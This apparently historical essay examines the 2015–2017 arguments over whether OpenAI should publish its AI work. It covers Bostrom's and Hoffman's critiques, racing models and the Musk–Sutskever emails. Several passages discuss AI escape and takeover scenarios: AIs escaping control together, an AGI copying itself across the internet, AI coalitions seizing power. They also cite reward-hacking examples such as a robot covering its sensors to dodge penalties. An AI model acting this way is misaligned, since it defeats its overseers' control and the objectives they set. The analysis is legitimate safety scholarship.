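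Hibbard and Goertzel defended openness without relying on the founders' favourite argument, that many AIs would restrain a dangerous one. Hibbard disagreed that there would be many, because he expected high costs to limit the number of early human-level AIs. He also expected the leaders to pull further ahead, since intelligence would earn money that could buy more intelligence. He thought children alive in 2016 would probably live in a world "shaped by a few large AIs", and he wanted transparency so that the public could oversee them.

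Bostrom examined the most plausible form of the founders' argument, which is that close competition makes it less likely that one system gets far ahead of the rest. If people lose control of one AI, others of similar ability, presumably still under human control, can constrain it. He called this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness.

His first objection was that several AIs might restrain one another without helping people. Many modern humans competed with each other while other hominid species were alive, and the competition did little for those species in the long run.

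Bostrom also thought that the AIs might fail together, because systems built from the same published code may all have the same flaw. He gave no figures, but suppose that ten AIs watch one another and the arrangement collapses if at least six escape control. If each has a 10% chance of escaping, independently of the others, the chance of collapse is about 1 in 6,800. If a shared flaw means that either all ten escape or none do, the chance is 1 in 10. Openness would probably create more AIs but make them more alike, so Bostrom could not say whether it would produce a more diverse set overall.

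Even sound systems can interact badly, and Bostrom cited the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, as evidence that very simple algorithms can. Advanced AIs that could plan, and perhaps coordinate in ways people cannot, might fail in new ways. A balance of power between them might also end if one AI, or a coalition, made a technological breakthrough. And if having many AIs did help with control, he thought it might be better for one developer to build them all, since that developer could make sure the AIs were evenly matched.

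The flaw that identical AIs share matters most for the risk of losing control of them. Altman had been asked about misuse by a Dr. Evil, and identical AIs might protect against that quite well, provided that they obey their owners and most owners are decent. But Bostrom worried that attack may become much easier than defence, in which case the other owners' decency wouldn't help.

Bostrom described assumptions under which the founders could be right. One was that AIs would add to safety merely by having different goals, even if they shared a design. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would not want to pay for an AI that worked partly for somebody else. Another was that no AI would be strong enough to seize control, alone or in a coalition. The AIs would then compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, much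 as companies do.

This picture also depends on a state that can regulate the AIs and enforce the law. Without one, Bostrom suggested, the world might look more like seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to side with the winner. Altman had compared the AIs to the "collective force of humanity", but people contain criminals through police and courts as well as by outnumbering them. The need for a state is awkward for the founders because a state able to police every AI would hold a great deal of power, which spreading AI widely was supposed to prevent.

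Musk later offered a different way to keep many AIs acting in people's interests. Carmichael writes in *Elon Musk* that Musk told Y Combinator a "neural lace" connecting brains to the cloud would let people collectively become the AI, leaving an "evil dictator A.I." powerless. If it worked, this would partly answer Bostrom's point about the other hominids, because the AIs would no longer be a separate group. But nobody had built such a device, and releasing code would not help create one.

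### Whom to trust

Alexander's case for secrecy depends on there being a Dr. Good, and Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, which lied about what its emissions software did and was protected by trade secrecy. He concluded that humanity should not trust its fate to "any organization creating AI in secret".

Hibbard most feared that internet companies' AI would eventually control society through persuasion, which could happen without a runaway AI or a Dr. Evil. The companies already gave people free services and charged clients for the chance to persuade those users. An AI that talked as well as a person could slip persuasion into conversation and create subtle peer pressure. Alexander had expected the government to regulate such abuses, but Hibbard replied that without an informed public watching, AI's complexity made it an ideal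 candidate for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators.

This is a good reply to Alexander's easy confidence in government, but it supports transparency about how companies use AI more than it supports open code. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, without needing the source code.

No discovery about the technology would settle all of the disagreement. If everyone had agreed with Hibbard in 2016 that only a few institutions could build human-level AI, Alexander would have had fewer careless builders to fear, but he could still have preferred a careful laboratory that kept its work secret. If everyone had agreed with Alexander that takeoff would be sudden, Hibbard's plan to detect secret projects in time would have failed, but he would still have had no reason to believe that the secret laboratory was careful. Hardware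 needs, the speed of takeoff and the chance of a shared flaw are matters of fact, even if the answers come too late. How much unchecked power to allow a group that says it is careful depends partly on its record, but also on whether one would rather risk a single untrustworthy group or many careless ones.

Both sides also relied on governments, Alexander to break up monopolies and Hibbard to shut down secret projects. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a later essay, favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do. Its author had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but came to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway. The essay notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

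## What other objections did observers raise between 2015 and 2017?

Alexander and OpenAI's founders disagreed about whether giving AI away was wise, but both assumed that publication would give people something powerful. Some observers doubted that assumption. Others shared Alexander's fear of publishing too much but thought a laboratory could safely publish part of its work. A few thought OpenAI's existence mattered more than what it published.

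### Openness as too little

Three days after the launch, Neil Lawrence argued in The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015) that open algorithms were only a first step. Lawrence was a machine learning professor and had chaired that month's conference in Montreal. He called OpenAI's plan to publish code and papers admirable but pointed out that Google and Facebook had already shared code.

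Lawrence compared machine learning to baking. The programmer writes a recipe, or method of learning, and the computer combines it with data to produce the system that makes decisions. Someone with only the recipe still needs eggs, flour and an oven. Google and Facebook had the equivalent in their vast records about users and huge computing centres. Academics had invented the ideas behind the recent advances, he wrote, but a lack of data and computing power had held them back. He thought this was probably why the companies gave their methods away so freely.

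He therefore asked how OpenAI would get enough data to make progress itself. He also thought that opening the benefits of AI to everyone would require a common source of good data, like a local farmers' market, which might be much harder to set up than a way of sharing recipes. He had an interest in the subject, having founded the Open Data Science Initiative in 2014.

If Lawrence was right, Alexander had less to fear, because Dr. Amoral could download the plans and still lack most of what was needed to use them. The founders, however, would have had more reason to worry, because Google could combine OpenAI's published algorithms with its own data, while OpenAI could not use Google's data. Publishing algorithms might then give the most help to the companies whose monopoly the founders most wanted to prevent.

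The argument works best for systems that learn from records of human behaviour, such as those that choose which adverts to show. It applies less well to some of OpenAI's earliest research, which was in reinforcement learning. There, a program learns by trial and error, and if it practises in a game or simulation it generates its own data. According to *Timeline of OpenAI*, a wiki chronology, OpenAI released a toolkit of such practice environments, called Gym, in April 2016 and a larger collection of games, websites and applications, called Universe, that December. Anyone could use them without Google's records, though large experiments still needed a lot of computing power.

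### Openness as too much

Other critics feared that OpenAI would create the problem it meant to solve. One such argument, from the days after the launch, was that if takeoff is so fast that a head start of a few hours lasts forever, openness fails for the reasons Alexander gave. If takeoff is slower, the argument went, clever people with time and money can catch up with any leader, so nobody needs OpenAI to prevent a monopoly.

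This goes further than Alexander, who accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI advanced slowly, and it goes too far. Even without a sudden acceleration, a company could keep its lead for decades if nobody else had its data or computers, which is roughly the situation Lawrence described. That could create a lasting monopoly, although publishing algorithms might not do much to prevent it.

In August 2016, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, looked for a compromise. The title of her essay used the word "clopen", a mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open. She understood why people feared leaving one company to build AGI and determine its values, and why they feared releasing AGI to anyone who might misuse it. Complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad" to her, so she asked which parts of the work a laboratory should share.

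She first separated technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. Following Bostrom, she considered it more dangerous to share technical information than strategic information, although Bostrom had worried that announcing expected progress might make a race worse.

Krakovna considered papers and data more essential to research than code. She also thought they were less dangerous to share, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. A team that tries to rebuild a neural network from a published description often can't get the same results, because performance depends on differences between computers and on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, often by trial and error.

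She argued that releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, especially before its makers had tested it thoroughly. Anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it would be hard to shut down or stop from copying itself across the internet. But she also thought releasing no code was a bad idea. Researchers had strong incentives to share some code, because they wanted recognition and wanted others to be able to replicate their results, and some parts could help with safety.

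Krakovna's example was the objective function, the rule that scores how well a system is doing. It is much the same as the "fitness function" in Altman's blog post. A separate piece of code, the optimiser, searches for ways to get a higher score. Krakovna suggested publishing the objective function and keeping the optimiser secret. The public could then see what the developer had built the AI to achieve, and perhaps check whether this represented society's values, without getting the means to build it.

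### Would Krakovna's separation work?

Publishing papers but keeping the code private would slow some people more than others. A hobbyist might never get the system to work, but a large company could assign a team of engineers to the problem and perhaps lose only a few months. A few months could be valuable, since the leader in Bostrom's example needed six months to finish its safety work. But the delay would be shortest for the competitors with the most money and computing power, who are also most able to build an AGI.

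Krakovna's view that data was among the safer things to share is harder to defend. Lawrence thought data was what most people lacked. If he was right, releasing a large and unusual data set might help a careless competitor more than releasing the code used to learn from it.

Publishing only the objective function, as proposed, would reveal crude mistakes. If a delivery robot gained ten points for each parcel and lost one point for each pedestrian it hit, anyone who read this rule could see that the designers had their priorities wrong, even without access to the optimiser.

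Suppose the designers raise the penalty to ten thousand points for each collision that the robot's sensors record. Most readers would probably approve, but a capable robot could avoid the penalty by covering its sensors. Whether it finds that solution depends on how well the optimiser searches, which the developer is keeping secret. The program that won a space-battle game by destroying its own ships had a similar fault, and a reader who had studied the scoring rule carefully might still not have expected the result.

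Developers also can't always write down what they want in a form that people can read. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict which clip they will prefer. The program then trains to score well on those predictions. Its objective function is a trained network, so publishing it would mostly mean publishing a long list of numbers. Outsiders could usefully test the network on their own examples, but they couldn't read it and decide whether they agreed with it.

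Outsiders would also have to trust that the laboratory had used the function it published. Krakovna acknowledged that it is "rather difficult to verify" how much technical information an organisation is sharing. An inspector who could see both parts of the code might confirm that they matched, but the public would then rely on the inspector rather than on openness.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* wanted every competitor in a race to have the best available techniques for controlling AI, but noted that competitors might need the developer's other technology to use them. Bostrom's recommendation to share safety techniques has the same difficulty.

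Krakovna's separation is therefore workable as a minimum standard of disclosure, but it can't show that an AI is safe. She asked for little more than such a standard, proposing that the leading companies write joint guidelines on what to share in the short and long term. She saw little downside to this. A company that follows the guidelines could lose ground to one that only pretends to, but companies could start with information that gives away little advantage, such as their goals.

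### The new laboratory as the problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on the control problem for years, welcomed OpenAI on the day it launched. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman and looked forward to working with them. He was excited about the laboratory and optimistic that it would produce promising safety research as well as more capable AI. He quoted OpenAI's statement about distributing AI broadly but gave no opinion on it.

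This welcome is poor evidence of what Soares thought. In a note added in November 2021, he called the optimistic sentence potentially misleading. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" but writing only from the optimism. MIRI hoped to collaborate with OpenAI, which gave it a reason to be polite in public.

Four days after the launch, MIT Technology Review (2015) published a comment from Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies the ethics of automation. OpenAI talked of helping everyone, and Lin questioned the founders' right to decide what counted as a good outcome. Some of its backers had well-known libertarian views that the public might not share. He also considered it ethically questionable that Musk's company Tesla was testing unfinished self-driving technology on public roads.

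The founders had a partial answer, since they wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills. If everyone has AI, no committee has to define a good outcome, because people can pursue their own. But this is also a view about what is good, and a fairly libertarian one. People who want elected governments to decide how powerful AI may be used would not get that from an open release, and they could not undo the release even if they later won the argument.

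Lin added that removing the financial incentive would not necessarily stop things from going wrong. A writer for the Digital Civil Society Lab had a similar doubt a week later. Robohub's extract, *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits* (2015), saw no reason to assume that a non-profit structure was enough to achieve OpenAI's aims. It asked whether a "lesser evil" was acceptable if AI was as serious a challenge as the founders suggested. The writer wanted institutions that could hold digital resources for the public's long-term benefit, and wasn't sure that the existing form of non-profit could do this.

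### A rival for DeepMind

In early April 2017, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman made a more drastic objection in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which he also posted on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, had just made its biggest grant yet, $30 million to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. Hoffman thought that people who wanted to make AI safer had ended up funding what was most likely to make it dangerous.

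Hoffman's distinctive claim was that a credible new rival made DeepMind more dangerous, whatever that rival published. He argued that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but with OpenAI close behind, it could no longer count on having the time. He also described how suspicion could lead one team to skip some safety work because it feared what the other would release. The other team, which trusted itself more than its rival, would notice and hurry too. In his view, publication added to the problem by helping more competitors catch up.

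The 2013 racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can show when this claim holds. If enmity is at its maximum and every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. Suppose that DeepMind leads by 0.8 and so runs a 20% risk of disaster. If OpenAI then arrives 0.3 behind DeepMind, the risk rises to 70%, even if OpenAI never publishes any code. But if another laboratory was instead already 0.2 behind DeepMind, the risk was already 80%, and OpenAI's arrival does not change it.

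In this version of the model, Hoffman is right only if OpenAI had become DeepMind's closest rival. Several of his readers denied that it had. One pointed out that Google Brain (Google's other AI group), Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI began. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind, though he thought Open Philanthropy had the same impression of the field. The finances also suggest that OpenAI was well behind DeepMind. *Timeline of OpenAI* reports that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a significant part of its budget. DeepMind's expenses that year were $442 million.

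Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was beginning but thought OpenAI had little to do with it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with deep roots in East Asian culture. Schreiber expected East Asian governments to respond by investing heavily, and believed that China would see attempts to slow research internationally as bad faith. He therefore wanted safety research to advance as fast as possible. If OpenAI could release a reliable set of safety tests, he wrote, it "might not matter who gets there first".

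Schreiber's plan works only if developers run the tests and act on the results. A test suite would greatly help Dr. Good, but Dr. Amoral could ignore it.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, replied to Hoffman in a personal capacity. He accepted that it is generally harder to coordinate more groups than fewer, but thought it nearly as plausible that adding a sufficiently well-intentioned group would help. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would really leave them to it because another laboratory would, all else equal, make matters worse. Christiano suspected that they really disagreed about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

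This is a strong reply, but two well-meaning teams could still hurry because each distrusts the other, which is the danger Hoffman described. The timeline summarises emails in which Altman told Musk on launch day that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and in which Musk later pressed for higher pay because he was concerned about DeepMind's dominance. Yet the two laboratories worked together on the 2017 research into human preferences, as a commenter pointed out to Hoffman that June. Laboratories can compete for staff and share safety research when neither thinks it is about to build a superintelligence, so this record is weak evidence of how they would behave if one of them did.

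Christiano also agreed that openness could make coordination harder by bringing more people into AI research, but he expected the effect to be small. He thought access to the results of 2017 would matter much less to future competitors than access to hardware and researchers. Competitors might also cooperate more if they practised openness. He added that the prospect of a monopoly on AI development had "always been extremely remote". This view helps explain why he thought openness did little harm, but it also undermines one of the founders' main reasons for wanting openness.

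He thought an unconditional commitment to publish everything "could certainly become problematic", and that OpenAI was most strongly committed to broad access to the benefits of AI and broad input into decisions about it. Another commenter wrote that OpenAI had become open in name only, and one said that Brockman and Sutskever had both stated that they would not release dangerous work. A commenter on LessWrong had heard from people at OpenAI that it was less open than its name suggested. He or she thought that Gym and Universe were open, however, and had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up progress.

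Hoffman wasn't reassured. He called the mixture of statements "strategic ambiguity" and wrote that if an organisation publicly promises to do something that experts consider harmful, people should complain, whether or not insiders have a better plan. This was a reasonable standard, because outsiders and competitors had to act on what OpenAI said in public. But it means he was partly criticising OpenAI's publicity rather than its conduct.

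### A distraction from harder problems

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was doing research that led towards superintelligence. If so, he was glad for them to share it, since useful technology that everyone can have makes the world richer. He objected that OpenAI presented this work as a route to safe superintelligence and so drew money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two similar organisations combined.

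Sarah Constantin, another commenter, developed this point. She thought Christiano was working on a comparatively easy problem, how to control systems much like existing ones, and saw nothing wrong with starting there. But because OpenAI was the most visible institution in the field, she feared technical people would mistake the easy problem for all of AI safety. They had an incentive to believe this, because it let them work on safety without giving up a conventional career in machine learning. She expected the real problem to require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

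Christiano answered that MIRI's researchers did not think his problem was too easy. As he understood them, they thought his approach could not work, but he gave it about an even chance of working. He wanted to try the easier approaches thoroughly before asking everyone to support a much harder one.

Jeffrey Ladish saw an advantage in the combination that worried Hoffman. He thought that whoever built AGI would have to take safety research seriously, and that machine-learning researchers were more likely to listen to people who had advanced the field than to MIRI. Hoffman doubted that this would be enough, because researchers could adopt the language of safety without doing safety work. His example was describing widespread access to AI as a safety measure, which was how OpenAI's founders had presented openness.

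### Sharing with rivals or with everyone

Readers of the LessWrong copy also disagreed about whether secrecy would calm a race. One wrote that if other people seemed to be developing a breakthrough in secret, it would be natural to distrust them, start a rival secret project and perhaps try to sabotage or steal theirs. This reader argued that working in the open would remove much of the reason for doing so, and would be good evidence that the developer wasn't trying to impose its values on the future. Another reader replied that giving a technology away makes it the minimum that every country must have, so any country with a university computer science department could become a combatant.

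The same disagreement continued in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2021 about Eliezer Yudkowsky's charge that OpenAI's launch had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation". One participant thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind, which is Hoffman's point about rivals. Another doubted there would have been much cooperation anyway.

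A third participant argued that a laboratory can take time to work on safety if it knows its competitors always publish, because it will never be more than a few weeks or months behind. The reply was that leading laboratories could get this benefit near the end by sharing their work with each other, without publishing it to the world and bringing in many more competitors. The first speaker answered that rivals would not suddenly begin to trust one another when AGI was close, and that they needed to build a history of sharing while it was still far away.

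## Did the objections reach OpenAI's founders, and what did they reply?

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders within 16 days of its publication, if they hadn't already seen it. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the laboratory they most feared, emailed Musk a link and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever wrote a reply within the hour, but sent it only to his colleagues.

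### The exchange of 2 January 2016

In his email to Musk, Hassabis said he had seen Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI giving interviews in praise of open-sourcing AI. He presumed they realised that this was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to the Slate Star Codex essay for the more obvious arguments and said there were other important considerations, but didn't list them. The full text is in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints emails from public records.

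Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. The email is marked 10:12 a.m. US Central time, and the forward is marked 8:18 a.m. with no time zone. The order makes sense if the forward's time is Pacific, two hours behind Central. Sutskever's reply supports this, since it is marked 9:06 in the version OpenAI released and 11:06 in the trial document.

| Message | Time in the header | Pacific time | Minutes after Hassabis wrote |
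|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis to Musk | 10:12:32 a.m., Central | 8:12 a.m. | 0 |
| Musk to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman | 8:18 a.m., no zone | 8:18 a.m. | about 6 |
| Sutskever's reply | 9:06 or 11:06 a.m., no zone | 9:06 a.m. | about 54 |
| Musk to Sutskever: "Yup" | 17:11:18, Universal Time | 9:11 a.m. | 59 |

Sutskever therefore had about 48 minutes to read and respond to a long essay, though he may have known it already. Musk agreed about five minutes later. The chain contains no reply to Hassabis.

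Musk was not inclined to take advice from Demis Hassabis. According to The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" OpenAI's openness could both help and hurt Hassabis. DeepMind could copy whatever OpenAI published, but a popular campaign for open AI would make DeepMind look bad for being more secretive.

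### What Sutskever conceded

Sutskever summarised Alexander's essay in one sentence, saying that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI. This is fair, except that Sutskever gave the unscrupulous person an "overwhelming amount of hardware", while Alexander had paid little attention to hardware. Sutskever could have raised hardware as an objection, as Hibbard did in March, but he mentioned it only in passing.

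He didn't dispute the argument. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely right "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

So Sutskever accepted Alexander's conclusion for the period when AI is near, but assumed that this period had not begun. Bostrom analysed the same plan and its weaknesses a few months later. Neither gave a test for when AI would be close enough, although Sutskever had just summarised a hard takeoff, the scenario in which the right moment would be easiest to miss.

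The only reason he gave for sharing was recruitment. He didn't mention the reasons the founders gave in interviews, which were preventing a monopoly and having many AIs restrain a bad one. This is weak evidence that he doubted those reasons, since he was writing a short email to people who already knew them well. But *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence, shows that Musk and Brockman were also thinking about hiring. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement was "to attract top talent". Brockman had told him in November that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire.

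In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He thought large computing clusters helped but mattered less. On this view, openness was very valuable to OpenAI because it attracted the people who would have the ideas. But publishing would also give away those ideas, the scarcest resource, which is a reason to worry about Dr. Amoral.

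### Earlier plans to hold things back

OpenAI's leaders had discussed limits on openness before Alexander wrote. When Altman proposed the lab to Musk in June 2015, he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered, "Agree on all." *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's running list of trial exhibits, describes a message from that October in which Altman suggested a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

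In a more specific email on 20 November, Altman said he planned to write into the bylaws that the board must consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and to refer to the rule in researchers' employment contracts. OpenAI (2024) published this email in a second post about Musk, in December 2024. In his reply, Musk objected to the proposed corporate structure and how staff would be paid, but not to this rule.

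Alexander ended his essay hoping that the founders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed one about four weeks earlier, though Alexander had no way of knowing that. The emails show the proposal but don't establish that the board ever reviewed a release.

The same correspondence also contains much more sweeping language. In November, Musk suggested naming the laboratory Freemind because it would create "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all", the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's approach. In his draft of the launch announcement, he wrote of disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible" and made no exception for dangerous technology. Altman kept the phrase in his revision and added no exception, although he had proposed the rule about board consent less than three weeks earlier. The founders seem to have believed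 in both broad sharing and exceptions for dangerous technology, without publicly reconciling them.

These messages also help interpret Musk's "Yup". Sutskever's email made several claims, and one word sent five minutes later doesn't show which of them Musk had considered. His agreement in June that some work might stay closed is better evidence of what he understood, and an exchange with Brockman in March 2016 about a magazine article is stronger evidence than either.

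### How the exchange became known

The emails stayed private for eight years. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and on 5 March OpenAI (2024) responded with a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, that included several of his old messages. OpenAI argued that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", citing Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup".

The quotation in the post stops at "not share the science..." and leaves out the parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being. OpenAI released the full email with the post, but someone who read only the main text would have missed that part of his view.

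OpenAI hid the name of the person who had sent the essay. A programmer signing as sdan (2024) posted a copy of the released emails the next day, with the word "MASK" in place of the sender. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, led instead with Musk's support for a for-profit company and his insistence on raising billions.

Knight (2024) reported that people tried to guess the hidden names, some with the help of AI. Several guessed that Hassabis had written an email about Google's advantage over OpenAI, but the trial exhibits show that Karpathy wrote it. In another email, Musk had said that humanity's future lay in one person's hands. Knight wondered whether that person was Larry Page, but the hidden name was Hassabis's.

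The trial settled who had sent Musk the essay. The court released the chain as Exhibit No. 516 on 1 May 2026, and *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* identifies Hassabis as the sender. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The Verge misquoted Hassabis slightly, writing that openness would not magically solve "the AI problem". The 2024 release and the text in Internal Tech Emails both have "the safety problem", a more pointed objection because OpenAI's leaders had presented openness as a way to make AI safe.

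There is little reason to doubt that the emails are genuine, since the 2024 release and the trial document match almost word for word. Selection is a bigger concern, because OpenAI first published this exchange to defend itself against Musk and so had a strong reason to choose messages in which he agreed to limits on openness.

### What OpenAI's staff said in public

Karpathy had already said publicly, days after the launch, that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything. But he was one researcher talking to a journalist, and Musk and Altman's interview with Levy was much better known.

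Sutskever made the next public statement later in January 2016, when he, Brockman, Karpathy and four colleagues answered questions on Reddit. Futurism reprinted an edited selection. Sutskever said OpenAI would constantly re-evaluate the best strategy, which "today" meant publishing papers and releasing code. He said that if OpenAI made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". He defined the "Open" in the name as wanting everyone "to benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible".

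He had given Musk nearly the same definition, including the word "fruits". The rest of his public answer is softer than the email. In private, he expected OpenAI to become less open as AI came closer, but in public he described a dangerous discovery that might or might not happen. He also spoke of being thoughtful about distribution, which is vaguer than not sharing the science, and he didn't mention recruitment.

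Brockman was blunter when a questioner asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. He replied that only the mission of benefiting humanity was immutable and that "everything else is a tactic". He said OpenAI would tell people about any change of approach unless doing so seemed unsafe, and that "we'll prioritize safety given an irreconcilable conflict". He also said that in very rare cases OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company, if an important collaboration required it.

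However, the exception about announcing changes weakens the assurance. If OpenAI could stop publishing and also decide that it was unsafe to say so, outsiders might not know the policy had changed and might be unable to tell whether OpenAI was still keeping its promise.

Someone at the session also raised the point Lawrence had made in The Guardian, that Google and Facebook had an advantage in their private data. Wojciech Zaremba, another founding researcher, answered that data mattered more urgently to a company that needed a strong result than to a researcher looking for a better model. OpenAI would mostly use public data sets and might build new ones. This answer explains how OpenAI could do research without Google's records, but not how ordinary people would benefit from a published algorithm if they had no data to use it with.

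Another questioner asked whether the team could build AGI within weeks if a genie gave them computer chips from the distant future. Karpathy said that with a chip from 2100 he wouldn't know what to do right away, because he would still lack data and algorithms. He thought that even with thousands of robots collecting data, researchers wouldn't know what software to run on them. His view is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers could reach superintelligence by adding neurons, though he wasn't answering Alexander. If he was right, OpenAI could publish for years without much risk.

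Wired's feature of April 2016 reached far more people. During fact-checking in March, Brockman sent Musk two draft answers for approval. The fact checker had asked whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better to delay sharing "a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away the benefits of all its research. Musk replied, "Sounds good."

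The checker also asked whether putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best chance against a dangerous AI in private hands. Brockman drafted a more modest version of what Altman had told Levy. He wrote that the idea that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check was appealing, "but I wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

The published article, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, says in its opening paragraphs that researchers would eventually share "most—if not all" of their work. That qualification, which may reflect Brockman's answer, is easy to miss because the next sentence says Musk and Altman aim to give away "what may become the 21st century's most transformative technology", and the headline describes a plan to set AI free. A casual reader would have thought OpenAI was promising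 to share more than Brockman had described to Musk.

The clearest denial came in July 2017 from Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2017) asked him what the name meant. Amodei said there had been a fair amount of misunderstanding early on, with some people thinking OpenAI was all about open source and others thinking for a while that it planned to build AGI without safety precautions and give everyone a copy. He said that "open" referred to distributing the benefits widely once somebody had solved the safety and control problems.

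Amodei had joined about seven months after the launch, and stressed that he hadn't chosen the name and was giving his own understanding. The misconceptions also came from inside OpenAI, since people who expected open source were repeating what Altman, a co-chair, had told Levy. Amodei's point about safety precautions was better supported, because the founders had never proposed to do without them.

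The interview was prominent among people who followed AI safety, and the podcast's summary stated that OpenAI was "not about open source". It was less clear what had replaced open source. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI would hand out the money if it built a very profitable AI, Amodei said that money might mean something quite different by then and that much of this was speculation. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI kept a promise to publish code, but in 2017 none of them could have said what would count as breaking a promise to share the benefits.

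### A private reservation or a public one?

One reading of this record is that OpenAI's leaders told the public something different from what they told each other. Musk and Altman made a sweeping promise in the interview that most critics read, and did not correct it when Hassabis objected. Sutskever then told both men that openness was temporary and useful for hiring, and Musk agreed within minutes. If researchers joined because they expected to share their work permanently, OpenAI benefited because they did not know its leaders saw openness as temporary.

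The other reading is that OpenAI had nothing to hide. Karpathy limited the promise in December 2015, before anyone had sent the founders the essay. Sutskever gave his definition of "open" on a public website in the same month as his email, and Brockman said there that safety would come first. Neither man was under legal pressure at the time, and both were speaking to machine-learning researchers, whom OpenAI wanted to recruit.

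The second reading is more accurate about the policy itself. Anyone who looked could have learned in January 2016 that OpenAI might stop sharing and that by "open" it meant shared benefits. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have said publicly that it expected to become less open as a matter of course, or that recruitment was a reason to share everything in the meantime. Both points would have mattered to a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI or a researcher deciding whether to join.

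The limits were also much harder to find than the promise, which Altman had made as co-chair in a widely quoted interview. The limits came mostly from researchers answering questions on a forum or a specialist podcast. In May 2016, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would turn the public against all closed-source AI. Brockman planned to tell them that OpenAI had no problem with people keeping things proprietary, and that it might one day earn revenue itself.

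## What do the critiques show about how the promise was understood?

Most critics wrote about OpenAI's promise of openness rather than the limits its staff placed on it. Their writing shows what attentive outsiders thought OpenAI meant to do, because critics have to interpret a policy before they can argue against it.

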